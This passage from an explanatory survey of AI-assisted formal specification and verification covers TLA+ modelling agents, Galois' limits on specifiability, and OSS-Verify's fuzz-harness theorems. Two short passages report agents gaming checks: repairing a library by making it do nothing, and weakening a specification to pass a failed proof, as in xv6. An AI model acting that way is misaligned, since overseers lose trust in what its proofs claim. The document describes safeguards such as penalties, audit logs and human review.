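Some empty properties are hard to filter out automatically. *TLA-Prover* (Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues, 2026) tests for them much as vacuity checks do for hardware assertions, by changing each property slightly and requiring TLC to find a violation of the changed version. But if the test changed "no holder" to "a holder" in the lock property, TLC would find a violation, and the useless original would pass the test.

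Agents have become much better at modelling existing code. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI models can write TLA+ models of real systems from their code. Its measures include conformance, which is the share of the real program's actions that the TLA+ model reproduces correctly when compared with logs, and the invariant score, which is the share of known requirements that the TLA+ model satisfies.

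| Reported | Writer | Systems | Conformance | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Etcd's version of Raft | 8% | 69% |
| May 2026 | Leading models, average | 11 systems | 46% | 41% |
| July 2026 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Five other systems | 70% | 84% |
| July 2026 | Specula with Opus 4.8 | The same five | 100% | 100% |

The rows cover different systems, so only the last two are directly comparable. The May figures come from an article by the same research group for SIGOPS, an association of operating-systems researchers. According to the article, AI models tended to reproduce the textbook version of a protocol. In ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates other servers, each server keeps only the latest vote from each of the others. The formal model Claude wrote also kept the old votes, so it could reach states impossible in the real system.

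Specula, the system in the last row, checks its work more thoroughly. Its agents read a system's code, documents and bug reports, then write both the TLA+ model and the invariants without human help (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026). Specula compares the model with logs from the running code. When TLC finds a violation, Specula tries to make the real program fail in the same way.

Specula found 249 bugs in 48 systems, 207 of them new. Developers had confirmed 68 of the 89 bugs the team reported. Checking a system took a median of 3.7 hours and cost $57. In March, Wayne had wondered whether the article would be obsolete by June. By July, much of it was obsolete for existing code, because trivial properties would not have exposed so many bugs. Properties about what must eventually happen remain a weakness. Wayne could not get Claude to write a good one, and fewer than 1% of Specula's invariants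 were of this kind.

The results are weaker when models start from prose, as a designer would. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, a 2026 study by the research group AI4FM, tested 30 mostly open-weight models using 205 specifications paired with plain-language descriptions. It reports that at most 8.6% of the models' attempts were semantically correct. The strongest current agents would probably do much better.

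### Who does the thinking

Brooker and Desai expect AI assistants to bring formal specification to many more developers. If the value of a specification lies in mechanical analysis, as Jackson and Wing argued, little is lost when a machine writes the model, provided the model is accurate. Engineers can then spend their time on the failing sequences instead of on writing the model. When the developers of libgomp, a library that helps compiled programs run on several processor cores, asked for help with a new patch, Specula ran for about six hours. People then spent an hour and a half confirming the two bugs it found, one of which had been in the code for at least five years.

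Some of the benefit of writing a specification seems to remain when AI agents write it. Of the 249 bugs Specula found, its agents found 49 while reading the code and building the model, before any search.

But the engineers do not gain the understanding that Lamport had in mind. In one network system, Specula's agent proposed the invariant that a link's two gateways are never both on standby. TLC found a legitimate exception, such as when one gateway takes over from the other. The agent revised the invariant, TLC found another exception, and after four rounds the invariant was right. An engineer who had worked through those four cases would know when both gateways may be on standby, but one who receives the finished invariant has to study it to learn this, and may not bother, just as Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not read the design note that recorded their vacuous theorem. Nobody has yet compared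 how well engineers understand a system after writing a specification and after receiving one.

Specula also depends on having finished code. Almost half of the violations it tried to reproduce came from mistakes in its own model or invariants, and it used evidence from the existing system to tell these from real bugs. During design there is no program to run, so someone has to judge whether a failing sequence reveals a flaw in the design or in the model. An agent could find in seconds the three steps that break the expiring lock, but how to repair it depends on whether the users would rather lose an edit or wait for a client that may never come back.

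## Systems for which no agreed specification exists

Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that, outside a few kinds of software, there is reason to believe that nobody can write a precise and coherent specification. The designers of the expiring lock could decide what it was for once they saw how it failed, but for a web browser or a word processor, there may be no consistent set of such decisions to write down.

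Galois distinguishes difficult work from work that is merely expensive. A verified version of GCC, a widely used C compiler, would cost an absurd amount, but CompCert shows that people know how to build one. Nobody knows how to begin on a verified browser, because nobody can state formally what a browser is. Galois predicts that if proofs became easy to produce, people would quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck. If Galois is right, specification not only adds to the work of verification but also limits which systems anyone can verify at all.

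### Five marks of a useful specification

According to Galois, the most useful specifications tend to have five characteristics:

- Fairly simple mathematics is enough to write them.
- They are easy to reason about, so people or tools can study the specification instead of the system.
- They draw a clear boundary around the system and describe what happens there.
- The system's designers and users broadly agree on them.
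- They change little when the system changes.

Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels have agreed specifications, and they are also the main successes of formal verification. Galois concedes that this is partly due to half a century of work on how to specify them, so more kinds of systems may come to have agreed specifications.

Most other systems have many partial specifications that contradict each other, such as manuals, tests, slide decks and the habits of the team. When Galois asked clients for a specification, some produced two slides and others a 7,000-page document. When Galois found that a system did not match the document, clients would reply that the difference didn't matter, or that they had changed that part six months earlier. Clients had often never thought about whether the system should allow some unusual behaviour until Galois asked. These are one company's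 anecdotes, told partly for comic effect, so they do not show how common the problem is.

*The Specification Spectrum* adds that for a messy application, the formal specification can be longer and harder to write than the program. It gives no measured example, but the claim is plausible because even seL4, a favourable case, has a specification more than half as long as its code.

### The PDF format

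PDF is hard to specify, even though it has a well-maintained standard, a huge supply of example files and many independent reader programs. Many real files break the standard, and PDF readers try to open them anyway because users blame the software when a file won't open.

Suppose a file records that an image takes up 100 bytes when it takes up 120. One reader might use the recorded number and show a damaged image, while another might search for the end of the image and show all of it. A specification that describes real readers would have to permit both results. A specification that required readers to reject the file would be precise, but a reader that followed it would lose users.

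Galois spent several years trying to specify the PDF format in SafeDocs, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. It worked closely with the PDF Association, which maintains the standard, and built a language, DaeDaLus, for describing formats. The resulting specification differs both from how existing PDF software behaves and from how Galois thinks it should behave. In a large collection of PDF files, most were neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

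The obstacle to verifying a PDF parser is the lack of an agreed specification, not parsing itself, since 3DGen produced verified parsers for network formats. Agreement can sometimes be reached later. Browsers once handled malformed web pages in different ways, but the current HTML standard prescribes how to parse any page, however badly formed. PDF is therefore good evidence that a format can still lack an agreed specification after years of expert work, but weaker evidence that agreement is impossible.

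### Proving only general properties

One approach is to prove properties that every program should have, such as memory safety. Memory safety means the same thing for a browser as for a calculator, so proving it doesn't require a specification of what a browser should do. Rust's compiler already checks it for ordinary Rust code.

Such properties leave out what the program is for. A word processor that saves a blank page instead of the user's letter can still be memory-safe. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls errors of this kind logic bugs. They break the implicit rules for how a program should work and rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* that Anthropic's AI methods found such bugs in macOS, Linux and the Rust compiler. A language model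 can often infer an implicit rule well enough to find a bug, but someone has to state the rule before a program can be proved to follow it.

### Turning existing tests into theorems

OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem, takes its statements from fuzz harnesses. A fuzz harness is a short program that passes random data to a library, and many open-source projects already maintain one. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the system works:

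1. It compiles the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V processors, adding checks that turn invalid memory accesses and undefined behaviour into crashes.
2. It combines this program with formal models of the processor and of Linux, and generates a theorem. The theorem states that the program ends normally, without a crash or a failed check, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes.
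3. A Claude agent proves the theorem in Rocq.
4. If the agent finds a real bug, it repairs the library. The system then generates a new theorem for the repaired version, and the agent proves that one.

An agent could prevent crashes by making the library do nothing. The system therefore penalises repairs, gives extra credit for proving which inputs a repair affects, and logs every repair for auditing.

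The project covered 239 harnesses in 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. They do not cover multithreaded programs.

A single translation rule produced all these theorems. Theorem's *lf-lean* presents such generators as a way to check correctness at scale "without marginal human effort". That description is fair for the theorems, though people had already put effort into the harnesses.

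Some harnesses test for more than crashes. If a harness compresses data, decompresses it and compares the result with the original, the theorem covers that round trip too. The compression format has a published standard, and the project also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows it. The round-trip theorem in lean-zip does not establish conformance to that standard.

Programmers' assertions are another source of statements to verify. In *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (2026), an agent built proof harnesses for the C projects curl and libuv, and existing verifiers then found assertion failures already known from the projects' histories.

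### Covering every legal caller

A fuzz harness usually makes one fixed sequence of calls, so a proof about it may not cover other programs that use the library. Lim and colleagues give an example in which a program opens a stream, reads from it in pieces and closes it. Suppose the stream has 64 bytes and the program asks for 40 twice. The library checks the second request against the total of 64 instead of the 24 bytes that remain, so it reads 16 bytes past the end. The harness reads only once, so verification misses the bug.

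They propose verification harnesses, which treat the input as a list of instructions to open, read or close. Across all inputs, such a harness should produce every legal sequence of calls. It has to skip illegal ones, because a crash after reading from a closed stream would be the caller's fault. An agent extracts the rules from the library's code and documentation and writes those about order in temporal logic. The rule for reading is

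(¬read W open) ∧ G(close → X(¬read W open))

The first part forbids reading before the stream is first opened. The second forbids reading after a close until the stream is opened again.

Lim and colleagues built such harnesses for 29 libraries that OSS-Verify had covered. These harnesses call, on average, 89.3% of a library's functions, compared with 22.1% for the fuzz harnesses. Fuzzing with them also exposed new bugs. But nobody has yet proved the corresponding theorems. These will be harder to prove because the library's state carries over from one call to the next. The agent would need an invariant that holds after any number of calls, for example, that the reading position never passes the end of the stream.

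The rules are now a trusted specification, and a rule that is too strict hides bugs, much as an overly strict assumption does in hardware verification. For example, the example harness in *Pre-QED* allows only one open stream at a time, although Lim and colleagues list the use of several open streams among the legal uses that fuzz harnesses miss. It also requests at most 63 bytes per read, while the original fuzz harness requests 64, the full size of the buffer. The old theorem would therefore rule out a bug that occurs only when the buffer is full, but the new one would not.

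The team checked each harness by hand against the documentation and reports that light inspection was enough. It left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two encryption libraries with more than 2,000 functions each, because a harness for either would be too large to review properly. Even with a perfect set of rules, verification would prove only that callers who follow them cannot make the library fail, so a read function that returned the wrong bytes could still pass.

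### A simple program as the specification

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura suggests that the user and an AI together write a slow but obviously correct program, which specifies the results. The AI then writes a fast version and proves the two equivalent. The zlib experiment followed this plan, although the proof for the fast version was unfinished when de Moura described the experiment.

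A related experiment used an existing program, CPython, as the reference. CPython is Python's main implementation, and in practice its behaviour defines the language. OpenNET reports that AI generated an interpreter for part of Python in Rust, with a proof in Verus that it follows a formal description of CPython's behaviour. To compare the new interpreter with CPython itself, the project ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining programs, roughly 850, were all known edge cases. So a large system without a formal specification can sometimes be given a usable one, at least in part.

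A reference program helps most when the real program is complicated because it has to be fast. A slow PDF reader would be simpler than a fast one, but its developers would still have to decide how to handle an image whose recorded length is wrong.

### When the old version is the standard

Galois notes that for some old systems, the system itself is the specification, and any change violates it. A team that rewrites such a program could prove that the new version always gives the same results as the old one. This proof requires no agreement about what the program should do, but the new version keeps the old one's bugs.

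An old payroll program might have a function that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. By the calendar's rules, a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. The two rules give the same answer for every year from 1901 to 2099, so nobody has noticed the mistake. In 2100 the function will wrongly add a day.

If the theorem requires the same answer for every year, a copy of the bug passes and a corrected program fails. The team could weaken the theorem or state the intended difference:

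| What the theorem requires | Copy of the bug | Corrected program |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer as the old code for every year | Passes | Fails |
| The same answer from 1901 to 2099 | Passes | Passes |
| The same answer, except "not a leap year" when 100 divides the year and 400 does not | Fails | Passes |

The middle theorem permits any answer for 2100. The last theorem is right, but whoever wrote it had to know the calendar's rule and decide to follow it. A failed attempt to prove the first theorem can produce 2100 as a counterexample, but that doesn't determine whether to fix the bug, because another program may already have stored payment dates that depend on the bug.

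Equivalence to the original program is a good specification when a team wants to translate the program into another language or make it faster without changing its behaviour. A proof of equivalence can't show that the original behaviour was right.

### Specifying only the core

Galois thinks most systems have a core that obeys some formal specification, and that outside this core even the designers may not know or care what should happen. A team could specify the core and rely on tests for the rest. For a word processor, it might prove that undoing an edit always restores the previous document, without specifying how the document looks on the page.

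Partial models can be useful even when nobody has a full statement of correctness. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how the head of Claude Code had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of Anthropic's software kits. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, accept that the bugs were real but point out that such a run does not show that the code is correct.

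The code around a verified core can still undermine it. The core has to exchange data with databases, caches and other unverified code, and the connecting code can contain bugs, as it did in Verdi and Chapar. Users may also take "verified" to cover the whole product. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) addresses this by stating what was proved for each cryptographic library, against which specification and under which assumptions.

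### When requirements change

Stability is the last of Galois' five marks, and the replies differ in how much upkeep they need when a feature changes:

| What the team proves | What someone has to revise |
|---|---|
| The program never makes an invalid memory access | Nothing |
| A fuzz harness never fails | The harness, if the calls or checks in it change |
| No legal caller can make the library fail | The calling rules, if the change affects them |
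| The program matches a simpler one | The simpler program |
| The program matches its old version | The list of intended differences |

The statements that need the least upkeep also leave the most behaviour unspecified. Equivalence between two versions of a program has an advantage here, because the list of differences can be short even if the program is huge. But a browser update that changes how text wraps would alter almost every page, and describing the difference could be as hard as specifying the layout.

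Lim and colleagues want developers to maintain and review the verification harness alongside the code, as the library's contract, while agents repair the proofs. This gives the job to the people most likely to know why a rule changed, but it does not cover changes from outside. *The Specification Spectrum* points out that an external library can change within hours or days and break assumptions that its users never wrote down. An agent could update the specification too, but it might also weaken it to get a failed proof to pass, as happened in xv6, so a person would need to see those edits separately.

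There is little evidence on how much work this upkeep takes. Repairing proofs after a change was a major task in seL4 and a routine one for the agents in xv6, but both are kernels with fairly settled interfaces. Neither project recorded how long people spent deciding on changed requirements and restating them, and that time is likely to matter most for a product that changes every week.

Galois doubts that starting with a rigorous specification would be worth the effort for most projects. It would prefer specifications that, like test cases, are useful immediately and take the team little effort. Harnesses come close to this. Developers were already using fuzz harnesses to find bugs before OSS-Verify turned the harnesses into theorems, and the harnesses from *Pre-QED* have exposed bugs although their theorems remain unproved.
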